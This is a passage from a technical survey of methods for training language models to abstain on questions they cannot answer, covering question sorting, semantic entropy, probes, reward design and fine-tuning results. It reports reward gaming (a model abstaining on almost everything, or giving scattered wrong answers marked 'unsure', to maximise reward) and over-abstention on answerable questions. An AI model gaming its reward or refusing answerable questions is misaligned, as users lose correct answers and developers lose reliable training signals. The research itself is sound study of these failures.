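Reinforcement learning can fail when the grader is poor. Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, with a grader based on fixed rules instead of a language model. On their main benchmark, with retrieved documents supplied, 3.6% of the trained model's responses were wrong, and its truthfulness score (the share right minus the share wrong) was −3.6. It therefore got almost nothing right and abstained on almost every question. With a language model as grader, the score was 37.2. A likely explanation is that the rules rejected correct answers in unexpected wording, so abstaining brought a higher average reward than answering.

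### A sort fits one model at one stage of training

Developers can reuse a labelled data set for any model, but they have to sort its questions again for each one. Cheng and colleagues tested this by training Llama 2 Chat 7B on its own sort and on sorts made for two other 7-billion-parameter models from 2023, Mistral and Baichuan 2. With its own sort, the trained model answered 28.6% of the test questions correctly and abstained on another 19.2% that it had known. These figures were 18.4% and 27.7% with the sort made for Mistral, and 8.9% and 36.4% with the one made for Baichuan 2.

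Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that part of that damage arose because the borrowed sorts contained more unknown questions, which taught the model to abstain more often overall. Their experiment does not separate this from the effect of marking the wrong questions. Kang and colleagues' control model is better evidence that matching the labels to the model matters, because it was trained on the right number of "I don't know" labels, placed on randomly chosen questions.

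Labels that sort questions into known and unknown can go out of date even when they were made for the right model, because fine-tuning changes which questions the model can answer. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on questions that it already answered correctly and with high certainty, then retested it on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. The model's correctness rose on 69% of the questions where it had started below 0.5. Training on a set that labelled those questions unknown would have taught the model to decline them even as it got better at answering them.

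The 69% probably overstates the problem, because on multiple-choice questions Zhu and colleagues measured correctness as the probability the model assigns to the right option. A rise from 0.10 to 0.11 therefore counts as an improvement, even though the question would still be unknown under most rules. To address the problem, they run this trial fine-tuning first, and if a question's correctness rises, they leave it out of the "I don't know" set.

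Wei and colleagues may have encountered the same problem in reinforcement learning. When they rewarded the model for abstaining on questions it could not answer before training, its average truthfulness over four benchmarks fell from 25.6 to 23.2. They attribute the drop to keeping the original sorting of questions while the model's knowledge boundary moved.

A sharp cut-off also gives different labels to questions that the model represents similarly. Zhu and colleagues compared the model's internal representations of the questions, the lists of numbers it computes from their text. Many unknown questions had representations very close to that of a known question, so the model was trained to answer one and abstain on the other. They argue that this is a cause of over-abstention. They reduced the overlap by training only on the known questions with the most certain answers and the unknown questions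 with the least certain ones.

### Correct answers without knowledge

*Rejection Improves Reliability* explicitly states the usual assumption that a correct answer counts as sufficient knowledge. This assumption easily fails on multiple-choice questions. As Yang and colleagues note, a model that knows nothing about a question with four options has a 25% chance of guessing right. If it guesses at random ten times, it gets at least one right answer 94% of the time, so the one-in-ten rule would sort nearly all such questions as known. The all-ten rule blocks random guesses, but a model that always picks option C when it doesn't know the answer still passes on every question where C is right.

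Answers to open questions are harder to guess, but a model may still guess someone's nationality from their surname, for instance. Researchers who want to measure knowledge therefore choose facts that are hard to guess. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) used only questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors.

Rephrasing a question can also turn a right answer into a wrong one, as Yang and colleagues observe. Reversing the question can have the same effect. A model may correctly answer that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, yet fail when asked which famous band played its first gig there.

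Calderon and colleagues build this into a stricter definition. They write four questions about each fact, two in each direction with different phrasings, and sample eight responses to each. If *g*(*q*) is the share of gradable responses to question *q* that are correct, the model knows the fact only if

*g*(*q*) > 0.5 for every one of the four questions.

Yang and colleagues, by contrast, test only whether the model can answer a question as worded, and do not try to measure its knowledge. This is a reasonable basis for training abstention, since a user also asks a question in one wording. But two phrasings of the same question can get opposite training labels.

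### Wrong answers without ignorance

A model can also store a fact but fail to produce it. To test for this, Calderon and colleagues gave models a passage from Wikipedia that stopped just before the answer, and asked them either to continue it or to answer a question about the missing fact. They call a fact encoded if the model is right more than half the time on at least one of these tasks. GPT-5 and Gemini 3, both from 2025, encoded 95–98% of the 2,150 facts. But when the models answered without first writing out intermediate steps, they failed to recall 25–33% of them under the four-question definition.

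That definition explains part of the gap. A model that passed each of the four questions independently 90% of the time would fail on 34% of the facts, although most users would say it knew them. The encoding figure may also be too high, because the passage gives the model clues and Wikipedia is a standard source of training text. But strict scoring alone would not predict the pattern of failures. For the strongest models, obscure facts were only a few percentage points less likely than popular ones to be encoded, while the difference in recall often exceeded 25 points.

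*Inside-Out* reports a more extreme case in three small open models from 2023 and 2024. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions and trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal state and estimates whether a given answer is right. On 9% of the questions, the model never produced the correct answer, but when the researchers added it to the list, the probe ranked it above every wrong answer. Even a rule that uses 256 samples would almost always sort these questions as unknown.

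Some of that 9% may be luck. In the paper's worked example, the 1,000 samples contained only four different wrong answers, and ranking the right answer and those four at random would put the right one first a fifth of the time.

For abstention, it may not matter whether a model lacks a fact or has encoded it but cannot recall it, because the user doesn't get the fact in either case and the model should still decline. The difference matters more when another method of answering lets the model recall the fact. Calderon and colleagues found that letting models write out intermediate steps recovered 40–65% of the facts that they had encoded but could not recall directly. Developers who sort questions without those steps, and then deploy the model with them, would teach it to decline questions it can answer. They should sort questions under the conditions in which people will use the model.

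### Errors that only labels catch

If a model gives the same wrong answer in all ten samples, sorting questions by agreement between samples would classify that question as known, and training would then reinforce the error. Comparing the answer with a label shows that it is wrong.

Such errors can come from the training text. Yang and colleagues give the example of a model trained on text in which Abraham Lincoln was the first US president. Its answer would match its training text but be false. They conclude that developers can fix such errors only by using an outside source of knowledge or editing the model directly. They assume these errors are rare on general-knowledge questions, where they think a wrong answer is more likely to be made up than learned from false text. They did not measure this, and the assumption is weaker for subjects that popular sources often get wrong.

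A model can also be consistently wrong because it confuses two things. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues asked Gemma 2 9B which company produced the Volvo B58. The Volvo B58 is a bus, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. The model gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%, so about eight of ten sampled answers would be "BMW". Asking the model to check its answers did not help much either, since it gave both "BMW Group" and "Volvo Buses" a 98% probability of being correct.

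The probe ranked both Volvo answers above all the BMW ones without using a label for this question, but the researchers had trained it on labelled answers to about 2,000 others.

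## Sorting questions without labelled answers

A model usually gives the same answer to a repeated question if it has learned the relevant fact, and often gives different answers if it hasn't. Developers can therefore sort questions without labels by sampling several answers to each one and treating agreement as a sign that the model has learned the fact.

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen et al., 2024) calls answers "confabulations" when they are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when asked what the drug sotorasib targets, a model sometimes answers KRAS G12C (correct) and sometimes KRAS G12D (incorrect). Because these answers conflict, we can tell without looking up the drug that at least one is wrong.

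### Entropy over answer strings

R-Tuning-U, the variant of R-Tuning that sorts questions without labels, measures disagreement by entropy. Zhang and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question at a temperature of 0.7 and computed

*u* = −Σ *p*(*a*) ln *p*(*a*),

where the sum runs over the distinct answers and *p*(*a*) is the share of samples that gave answer *a*. The entropy is 0 if all ten answers are the same and ln 10, or about 2.30, if all ten differ. If seven answers are "Lisbon", two are "Porto" and one is "Madrid", then

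*u* = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80.

This calculation doesn't use the correct answer. The entropy is 0.80 whether the right city is Lisbon, Porto, Madrid or none of them. Entropy also measures how widely the answers spread, which is not quite the same as the share that match the most common answer. A question with five "Lisbon" and five "Porto" answers has an entropy of 0.69, so it ranks as more certain than the first question, even though neither city gets as many votes as the first question's leading answer.

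A simple method marks the half of the questions with the most varied answers as unsure, regardless of how much the model knows. If the model can answer 90% of the training questions, this mislabels at least 40% of them.

They compared the two sorts using average precision, which is high when a model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. They tested three open models from 2023 with 3 to 13 billion parameters. On ParaRel, a set of fill-in-the-blank facts rewritten as questions, R-Tuning-U scored higher than the labelled sort in all six comparisons, by 0.1 to 3.6 points. On the multiple-choice MMLU questions, it did better in only two of six.

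### Entropy over meanings

String entropy goes wrong when a model words the same answer in different ways. Suppose ten samples state in ten different sentences that fado is the national music of Portugal. Every string is different, so the string entropy is 2.30, the highest possible value, although the model never wavered. Semantic entropy corrects this by counting meanings instead of strings:

1. Sample several answers to the question, typically ten.
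2. Use a second model to check whether each answer entails the other, for each pair the grouping requires.
3. Put two answers in the same group if the entailment holds in both directions.
4. Compute the entropy over the groups.

With *M* samples and groups *C*₁, *C*₂ and so on,

semantic entropy ≈ −Σ (|*C*ᵢ|/*M*) ln(|*C*ᵢ|/*M*).

The ten sentences about fado form one group, so their semantic entropy is 0. The Lisbon example still scores 0.80, because its three answers mean different things. These scores use the discrete version of the measure. The standard version weights each answer by the probability the model assigns to it. Farquhar and colleagues found that the discrete version performs about as well, and it also works when only the model's text is available.

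The entailment check has to take the question into account. "Paris" on its own does not entail "The capital of France is Paris", but it does as an answer to "What is the capital of France?" Grouping can still fail when some answers are more specific than others. Farquhar and colleagues asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and some answers gave 1 October 1998 while others gave only 1998. The full date entails the year, but the year does not entail the full date, so the method split the answers into two groups and treated the model as uncertain.

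The system can also make the opposite mistake and merge answers that differ in meaning. OATML's *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a blog post from the Oxford group that developed the method, describes the system merging "brain" and "central nervous system" as answers to a question about what encephalitis inflames. The post estimates that semantic entropy takes about ten times as much computation as answering the question once.

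Farquhar and colleagues tested how well semantic entropy predicts wrong answers, using five question sets and six open models from 2023. They report the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. A useless measure scores 0.5. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, against 0.691 for entropy over wordings and 0.687 for a classifier trained on labelled answers. An unlabelled signal can therefore detect errors as well as a labelled one, though training a model on that signal is a further step.

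### Fine-tuning on semantic entropy

Tjandra and colleagues took that step with Llama 3 8B Instruct, an open model from 2024. They drew 2,000 training questions and 500 validation questions from each of four sets: TriviaQA, Natural Questions, the life-science set BioASQ, and the reading-comprehension set SQuAD. They removed any accompanying passages, so every question was closed-book.

For each question, the researchers generated one standard answer at a temperature of 0.1, which makes the output nearly deterministic, and ten more at a temperature of 1.0 to measure entropy. If the entropy was above a cut-off, the training target was "I don't know the answer." Otherwise, it was the model's own standard answer. They ran the experiment once with answers of a few words and once with full-sentence answers, which the paper calls long.

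They tried nine entropy cut-offs, from 0.25 to 2.25. At the lowest, a question counts as known only if all ten answers agree, since even a nine-to-one split has an entropy of 0.33. At the highest, a question counts as unknown only if all ten answers differ in meaning. They kept the cut-off that gave the lowest (best) accuracy-engagement distance (AED) on the validation questions, then trained with three random seeds.

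The table gives the average AED for each method. Llama 3 70B and DeBERTa, a much smaller model trained to detect entailment, each grouped the answers separately. In this comparison, R-Tuning and R-Tuning-U also used the model's own answers as targets, so the methods differ only in how they sort the questions.

| Test | Semantic entropy (Llama 70B) | Semantic entropy (DeBERTa) | R-Tuning | R-Tuning-U | Untrained model |
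|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence answers, same question set | 0.364 | 0.411 | 0.399 | 0.521 | 0.380 |
| Short answers, same question set | 0.428 | 0.427 | 0.469 | 0.438 | 0.467 |
| Sentence answers, other question sets | 0.406 | 0.432 | 0.438 | 0.541 | 0.425 |
| Short answers, other question sets | 0.473 | 0.482 | 0.508 | 0.485 | 0.525 |

The reduction in hallucination rates of up to 30.1% claimed in the paper's introduction is the fall in AED from 0.521 with R-Tuning-U to 0.364 with semantic entropy. AED combines wrong answers with missing right ones, so the fall does not show how many wrong answers the method prevented. R-Tuning-U is also a weak baseline here, because it did far worse than the untrained model. It uses string entropy, which counts varied phrasing as a sign of ignorance, and this is a much bigger problem for sentences than for two-word answers. Compared with the untrained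 model, semantic entropy lowers AED from 0.380 to 0.364, or about 4%.

The gain over the untrained model was clearer with short answers, at 8% on the same question set and 10% on other sets. With sentence answers, the gain depended on which model grouped the answers. Training with DeBERTa's groups led to a worse AED than no training, and the groups that helped came from a model nearly nine times the size of the one being trained.

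The comparison favours the entropy methods in two ways. Tjandra and colleagues chose the best of nine cut-offs for them, while R-Tuning has no cut-off to adjust. The results in the rows for the same question set also come from the 500 questions used to choose that cut-off. The rows for other question sets do not have this second problem, and the gains there are of similar size.

Despite its better average, the model trained using semantic entropy with Llama grouping did worse than the untrained model in four of the 18 combinations of training and test set with sentence answers. It did better in 13 and tied in one. Three of the four losses were on TriviaQA after training on another set. The untrained model already did best on TriviaQA, so abstaining there could prevent the fewest errors and risked losing many correct answers. Tjandra and colleagues suspect that their small training sets and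 light fine-tuning method limited the results.

### The retest on ParaRel

An and Xu retested these methods in 2025 after training on 15,000 ParaRel questions. On ParaRel itself, Llama 3 8B Instruct reached a reliability F1 (on a scale of 0 to 100) of 79.0 with R-Tuning, 76.6 with semantic entropy and 75.2 with R-Tuning-U. R-Tuning, which sorts questions using labelled answers, also scored highest on Qwen2.5 7B, with 82.7 against 76.5 for semantic entropy and 70.1 for R-Tuning-U.

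On TriviaQA, all three methods did badly. The Llama model answered 68.4% of the questions correctly before training, but only 26.3% after R-Tuning, 24.0% after training with semantic entropy and 20.4% after R-Tuning-U. Much of the drop came from the trained models abstaining too often. Prompting the untrained model to add "I am sure" or "I am unsure" after each answer gave a reliability F1 of 55.0, higher than with any of the three methods.

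Tjandra and colleagues reported much better results. Their semantic-entropy models had an AED of about 0.25 on TriviaQA with short answers after training on other datasets, whereas a model that gets only 24% of questions right has an AED of at least 0.54, even if it never gives a wrong answer. An and Xu don't state the cut-off they used, so a stricter one might explain part of the difference. But R-Tuning has no cut-off and lost almost as much, so the ParaRel training questions are a more likely cause.

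### A reward for confidence in each answer

Entropy is a single score for the whole question. In the Lisbon example, the seven matching answers and the single "Madrid" share that score. An and Xu wanted the model to learn which of its answers to trust, so they scored each answer separately.

Their method uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that samples several responses to a question and compares each one's reward with their average. The model writes ten responses, each an answer followed by "sure" or "unsure", and DeBERTa groups the answers by meaning. A response earns 1 point for "sure" if its answer's group has at least five members, or 1 point for "unsure" if the group is smaller. If the answers split seven, two and one, the seven majority responses earn the point for "sure" and the other three for "unsure". If they split five and five, all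 ten responses earn the point for "sure", although usually no more than one of the two answers can be right.

At test time, "unsure" counts as an abstention. The model still has to write the answer first, so generation takes three to four times as long as answering directly.

Before training, An and Xu removed every question with a semantic entropy below 1. This excluded any question on which seven or more of the model's ten answers agreed, so the model learned mainly from questions it answered inconsistently. They feared that easier questions would teach it to abstain too rarely.

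With the confidence reward alone, the model abstained on almost everything, because it could get the full reward by producing scattered wrong answers and marking each one "unsure". An and Xu therefore added a second reward for answers that matched the ground-truth label, and weighted it four times as heavily as the confidence reward.

The table shows reliability F1 scores for Llama 3 8B Instruct. The third method uses GRPO with questions sorted by semantic entropy. SciQ is a set of science exam questions.

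| Method | ParaRel | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 79.0 | 49.5 | 43.5 | 39.5 |
| Semantic entropy, supervised | 76.6 | 47.7 | 40.0 | 31.0 |
| Semantic entropy, GRPO | 73.9 | 65.0 | 49.5 | 57.0 |
| Per-answer confidence, GRPO | 74.3 | 70.8 | 61.3 | 62.3 |

The new method did best on every set except the one it trained on, and it kept TriviaQA accuracy at 61.7%. But on TriviaQA, 17 of the 23 points gained over supervised semantic entropy came from switching from supervised training to reinforcement learning. Some of the remaining six may come from labels rather than from scoring answers separately, because the paper does not specify whether the third method also received the reward for correct answers.

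### Reading the boundary from internal representations

Sampling is an indirect way to find out what a model knows. *Purging the Gray Zone* (An, Lou and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the model's hidden state, the list of numbers **x** that its final layer computes at the last token of the question. The researchers asked the model 10,000 TriviaQA questions, marked each answer right or wrong, and trained a linear probe to predict the mark from **x**.

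The probe learns weights **w** and an offset *b* that define a flat boundary between known and unknown questions. A new question's signed distance from this boundary is

*d* = (**w** · **x** + *b*)/‖**w**‖.

The probe predicts a right answer when the distance is positive and a wrong answer when it is negative. An and colleagues applied the probe to the rest of the TriviaQA training set and kept the quarter of the questions farthest from the boundary on either side. They fine-tuned the model to answer the questions with positive distances and say "I don't know" to those with negative distances.

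They discarded the rest because known and unknown questions overlap near the boundary, in what they call the gray zone. On the 10% of questions closest to the boundary, the probe's AUROC was below 0.6, hardly better than chance. Zhu and colleagues filtered their training questions to reduce the same kind of overlap.

On Llama 3 8B Instruct, the method raised the reliability F1 from R-Tuning's 74.4 to 77.1 on TriviaQA, from 58.7 to 64.0 on Natural Questions and from 63.5 to 68.3 on SciQ. On Qwen3 8B, an open model from 2025, the gains outside TriviaQA were smaller, between 0.5 and 2.9 points. Distance affected the score with Qwen3 8B on TriviaQA, where training on the farthest quarter gave 77.6, on a middle quarter 74.6 and on the nearest quarter 73.2.

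An and colleagues also tried a simpler filter, keeping only questions the model got right in all ten samples or wrong in all ten. This scored 76.2 on TriviaQA, slightly below the main version but above a variant that probes the hidden state after the answer (75.6). Much of the benefit may therefore come from leaving out doubtful questions, however developers identify them.

The method still needs labels, both to train the probe on 10,000 labelled questions and to supply ground-truth answers as targets for the known questions in the fine-tuning set. Developers could avoid the second use by making the model's own answers the targets. They could then sort any number of questions with a fixed set of labels, provided the probe still worked on the new subject. Farquhar and colleagues found that their own classifier, which was also trained on labelled data and used hidden states, performed worse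 when the test questions came from a different dataset than the training questions.

### How label-free the methods are

All the methods described so far use labels at some stage before evaluation. A more recent method comes closer to avoiding them. In *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?*, Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026) took a single answer to each question and averaged the log-probabilities that the model assigned to the answer's tokens. They then trained the model to say "I'm not sure" to the questions with the lowest averages and to repeat its own answer to the others.

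The table shows whether each method uses labels at four of the five entry points. The fifth is evaluation, where every method uses them. A dash means the method has no such step.

| Method | Labels for sorting | Labels as target answers | Labels in the reward | Labels for the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning-U | no | yes | – | no, always half |
| Semantic-entropy fine-tuning | no | no | – | yes |
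| Per-answer confidence reward | no | – | yes | no, half the samples |
| Probe on hidden states | yes | yes | – | yes |
| Token-probability fine-tuning | no | no | – | yes, indirectly |

Tjandra and colleagues describe their method as label-free, which is nearly true, since it needs only 500 labelled questions to choose a cut-off. R-Tuning needs 2,000 to sort the training set. An and Xu's method depends more heavily on labels, because every training question needs one for the reward that keeps the model from abstaining on everything.

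Asaria and colleagues used labels less directly. They trained a second version of each model on questions sorted with labelled answers, then set the cut-off for the label-free sort so that both versions answered about the same share of questions. On six open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, they found no statistically detectable difference between the two versions. For Llama 3.1 8B, 44.5% of the untrained model's answers were wrong, compared with 14.9% after labelled training and 16.4% after label-free training, at about 38% coverage.

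This is encouraging, but the test was too small to show that the two ways of sorting work equally well. It had 700 questions, and at 8% coverage the smallest Qwen model answered only about 56 of them. An error rate measured on 56 answers is uncertain by about 12 percentage points either way. Asaria and colleagues acknowledge that not finding a difference does not prove that there is none.

A fully label-free pipeline would sort questions by agreement among the model's sampled answers or by token probability. It would then train the model to give its own answer to questions above a cut-off and a fixed abstention phrase to the rest. Developers would choose the cut-off beforehand, for example by requiring seven matching answers out of ten or by deciding what share of questions the model should answer. They would also have to decide beforehand when to stop training, and would use labels only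 to evaluate the finished model.

The drawback is that developers would not know what chance of being right their threshold corresponds to. If seven out of ten answers match, the chance that they are right is not necessarily 70%. A developer who wants the model to answer only when that chance exceeds 75% would have to check some answers to find out how much agreement to require.

### When the model is consistently wrong

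The main objection to all these methods, raised earlier, is that a model looks certain when it gives the same wrong answer every time. In an early example from *SAC3* (2023), ChatGPT repeatedly answered "Is pi smaller than 3.2?" incorrectly.

Such errors don't always come from missing knowledge. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) reports many wrong answers that had high probability and low semantic entropy, on questions where the model had the correct knowledge. *HACK* (2025) found the same kind of error at a sampling temperature of 1, and more of it at 0.5. Lower temperatures make samples more alike, so a cut-off chosen at one temperature is not valid at another.

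The strongest evidence for this objection comes from Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*. They tested five base models and their instruction-tuned versions, which had received supervised and preference-based training, on about 22,000 trivia questions. They called an answer confident if its average token probability was at least 0.95. The base models gave 38 to 104 confident wrong answers each, while the instruction-tuned versions gave 560 to 2,061, or 10 to 35 times as many. When they sampled ten more answers to these questions, 68.4% of the errors were stable, meaning that the model repeated the same wrong name.

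Huang and colleagues also report that the AUROC of semantic entropy fell from 0.78 on base models to 0.51 on instruction-tuned ones, which would make it useless for sorting. This is hard to reconcile with the 0.78 to 0.81 that Farquhar and colleagues got on instruction-tuned models. The likely explanation is that Huang and colleagues sampled on the confident errors, so the 0.51 probably describes only the most confident answers.

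Supporters of agreement can reply that consistent errors are a minority. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method, semantic entropy, cannot catch these errors, but it still beat the alternatives in tests that counted them as errors. In Huang's data, confident errors made up 5% to 16% of wrong answers from the instruction-tuned models. Some less confident errors may also be consistent, so the share of consistent errors could be higher.

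In *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation*, Gkountouras, Jukić and Titov (2026) directly tested the effect of training models on wrong answers they give repeatedly. They trained models on their own most common answers to maths and science problems, without labels or abstention. The most common answer was wrong and had at least half the votes on only 41 of 1,493 problems. Accuracy on those 41 fell by 3.0 points, while it rose by 21.5 points on the 239 problems where the most common answer was right but had less than half the votes. The harm could be greater for factual questions, where a popular misconception can produce the same wrong answer every time.

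Developers could also measure confidence before instruction tuning, using the base model to sort questions and then training the instruction-tuned model. In Huang's data, only 3% to 4% of the base models' confident answers were wrong, compared with 11% to 26% for the instruction-tuned versions. However, base models reached that level of confidence on only 6% to 13% of questions, so the cut-off would have to be lower. The sorting would also not reflect any change in what the model can answer after tuning.

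Labels may not solve the problem either, because they can identify a consistent error in the training set, but the trained model then has to recognise new errors of the same kind without them. Huang and colleagues read the predictions of each layer in Mistral 7B and found that confident answers formed in the same late layers whether they were right or wrong, with no early sign to tell them apart. But the probe that ranked "Volvo" above "BMW" suggests that hidden states sometimes do contain such a sign.

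When all ten answers to a question agree, they can still be wrong. Developers can at least estimate how often this happens by checking a random sample of such questions against a reliable source. If about 10% of the agreed answers are wrong, a sample of 200 questions would give the error rate to within about four percentage points.

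## Supervised fine-tuning on answers and abstentions

After sorting the training questions into known and unknown, developers write a target response for each one and fine-tune the model to reproduce it. The target is an answer for known questions and an admission of a lack of knowledge for unknown ones. This admission can take several forms.

### Target formats

Suppose a model can say where the airline Lion Air has its headquarters (Jakarta) but not where the tennis player Blaine Willenborg was born (Miami). For these two questions, taken from Zhang and colleagues, the table gives the target responses in five formats, with some phrases shortened.

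| Format | Known question | Unknown question |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | Jakarta. | Miami. |
| Replace the answer | Jakarta. | I am unsure about the answer. |
| Append a statement | Jakarta. Are you sure...? I am sure. | Miami. Are you sure...? I am unsure. |
| Append a token | Jakarta. | Miami, then a special "I don't know" token |
| State confidence first | I'm about 90% confident..., and the answer is Jakarta. | I apologize, but I'm not able to provide an answer. |

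Replacing the answer with an abstention keeps the unknown fact out of the training data. But the model then either answers or abstains, so developers can't easily see what it would have answered or adjust its caution later. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues preferred to append a statement to the answer. In R-Tuning, the model answers first, then the software adds the "Are you sure" question and compares the probabilities of "sure" and "unsure".

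Appending "I am unsure" still trains the model to produce "Miami", an answer it doesn't know, and Gekhman and colleagues found that long training on unknown facts causes other errors. Also, because Zhang and colleagues took the answers from the labels, "I am unsure" always follows a correct answer in training, whereas in use it should follow the model's own wrong answers, such as "New York". Since the training data contain no wrong answers, the model has to learn from the question alone when to express doubt.

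None of these formats works well for longer responses, which can be partly right. In *High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)*, Franzmeyer, Sravankumar and colleagues (2026) build training data from what the model can and cannot reliably generate, so that the model can abstain from part of a response.

For known questions, the target can be the label or one of the model's own correct responses. The model already gives its own response fairly often, so training on it mostly teaches the model when to abstain. Training on the label may also teach it new wording.

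Fine-tuning a model on answers it doesn't know can make it less accurate on questions it could already answer. As a control, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 Chat 13B on 8,000 TriviaQA questions, using the labelled answer instead of an abstention as the target for each question the model didn't know. On 1,000 questions that the original model had generated and could answer, accuracy fell from 100% to 87.7%, while every version trained to abstain stayed above 95%. The control changed only the targets for unknown questions, so it doesn't show how much the choice of target matters for known ones.

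### The mix of answers and abstentions

The sort determines how many questions of each kind are available, but developers can keep more of one kind than the other. Suppose they keep a share *a* of the known questions and a share *b* of the unknown ones. If a share *p* of the questions on some subject are known, the share of training targets on that subject that are answers is

*ap*/(*ap* + *b*(1 − *p*)).

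This is above one half when *p* > *b*/(*a* + *b*). A model that reproduces these shares and takes the likelier option would answer only when *p* is above that value, so the mix sets the threshold for answering. When *a* = *b*, the threshold is 1/2.

Zhu and colleagues trained on four abstentions for every answer. If half the available questions are known, then *b* = 4*a* and the threshold is 0.8, which matches a penalty of 4 points for a wrong answer. Their TriviaQA questions were close to that split, since Llama 3 8B Instruct was right less than half the time on 48% of them. The calculation is rough, because real models don't reproduce the shares exactly and Zhu and colleagues did not pick the questions at random.

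Adjusting the mix can't make up for a bad sort, as Kang's control model showed.

### The loss

Most of these methods use the standard loss for fine-tuning, the average negative log-probability of the target's tokens:

loss = −(1/*T*) Σ ln *P*(*x*ₜ | question, *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁).

The sum covers the *T* tokens of the target and excludes the question. In the replacement format, the target for an unknown question is only the abstention phrase. In the appended format, the target includes both "Miami" and "unsure", so the same example trains the model to state an unfamiliar fact and to express doubt about it.

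*What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) reduces the first effect by weighting each example. The method samples five answers to a question and multiplies the loss by

*w* = (5*k* + 1)/6,

where *k* is the share of the five that are correct. A question the model always gets right has a weight of 1, and one it always gets wrong has a weight of 1/6. Only the questions it always gets wrong receive an "I don't know" token after the answer. The paper reports that appending the token worked better than replacing the whole response with it.

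### R-Tuning's results

In 2023, Zhang and colleagues tested R-Tuning on three open models released that year. They used two training sets, one with 5,575 ParaRel questions and one with 2,448 multiple-choice MMLU questions, and trained each model for a single pass through the data. They held out about half the subjects in each data set to test the models on unfamiliar kinds of questions.

The table lists average precision for R-Tuning, followed by ordinary fine-tuning. A model that ranked its answers at random would have an average precision about equal to its accuracy.

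| Test questions | OpenLLaMA 3B | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, training subjects | 93.23 / 92.89 | 93.64 / 93.32 | 94.44 / 94.00 |
| ParaRel, other subjects | 69.41 / 68.42 | 74.61 / 78.08 | 77.30 / 64.12 |
| MMLU, training subjects | 24.96 / 24.19 | 59.05 / 58.16 | 68.87 / 51.93 |
| MMLU, other subjects | 24.75 / 26.08 | 68.69 / 66.38 | 77.41 / 67.38 |

R-Tuning scored higher in ten of the twelve comparisons, but by less than a point in six of those ten. It scored 3.47 points lower with LLaMA 7B on the other ParaRel subjects and 1.33 points lower with OpenLLaMA 3B on the other MMLU subjects. The smallest model scored about 25 on MMLU, which is what random guesses with random confidence would score on four-option questions.

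The three large gains, of 10 to 17 points, were all on the 13-billion-parameter model. In two of these cases, ordinary fine-tuning scored lower on this model than on the 7-billion one, so part of the gain comes from a weak baseline. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the method works better on larger models, but three sizes are limited evidence for a trend.

They also tested a replacement version, which used one of 16 phrases, such as "It is not known", as the training answer to each unknown question. On the ParaRel training subjects, LLaMA 7B then answered 44.1% of the questions and got 86.0% of those right. That is 37.9% of all questions, almost the same as the 37.8% it got right before training, whereas ordinary fine-tuning raised the figure to 63.7%. The replacement version gave wrong answers to 6% of all questions, compared with 36% for ordinary fine-tuning, but it did not teach the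 model answers it could have learned.

The replacement version did much worse on MMLU. On the training subjects, LLaMA 7B answered only 9.6% of the questions. OpenLLaMA 3B answered 5.8% and was right on 22% of those, no better than guessing.

*What Models Know, How Well They Know It* compared R-Tuning with the paper's own weighted method on Llama 3.2 3B, an open model from 2024. It reports how many correct answers each method flagged as doubtful, and the share of wrong answers each method flagged can be calculated from its other figures. HaluEval contains general questions, MedQA contains medical exam questions, and SciQ contains science questions.

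| Test | R-Tuning: right answers flagged | R-Tuning: wrong answers flagged | Weighted: right answers flagged | Weighted: wrong answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 50% | 90% | 11% | 56% |
| MedQA | 75% | 90% | 22% | 51% |
| SciQ | 44% | 74% | 4% | 22% |

The weighted method causes much less over-abstention than R-Tuning, but it also misses many more errors. Much of the difference probably comes from its sorting rule, which marks a question as unknown only after five wrong answers, while R-Tuning's usual rule needs one. If a flagged answer counts as an abstention and a wrong answer loses 1 point, R-Tuning scores higher on HaluEval and MedQA, and the weighted method scores higher on SciQ.

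### Results from *Alignment for Honesty*

Yang and colleagues compared four ways of writing the targets, all on Llama 2 Chat 13B with the same 8,000 TriviaQA questions:

- Absolute: one of the model's correct responses if at least one of ten was correct, and otherwise an apology for not being able to answer.
- Confidence, in numbers: the same sort and the same apology, but each answer begins with the share of the ten responses that were correct.
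- Confidence, in words: the same, with phrases such as "I'm absolutely certain" in place of percentages.
- Multisample: all ten responses as separate examples, with each wrong one replaced by the apology.

Prudence is the share of abstentions among the questions that the model failed to answer correctly both before and after training. Over-conservativeness is the share of questions that the model answered correctly before training but declines to answer afterward. The honesty score is the average of prudence and 100 minus over-conservativeness, so always answering and always abstaining both score 50.

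| Method | Prudence | Over-conservativeness | Honesty | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0 | 0 | 50.0 | 73.7 |
| Prompt only | 33.8 | 12.5 | 60.6 | 64.7 |
| Absolute | 47.7 | 9.9 | 68.9 | 71.3 |
| Confidence, in numbers | 61.1 | 12.4 | 74.4 | 69.8 |
| Confidence, in words | 58.9 | 10.7 | 74.1 | 73.3 |
| Multisample | 67.7 | 15.9 | 75.9 | 68.9 |

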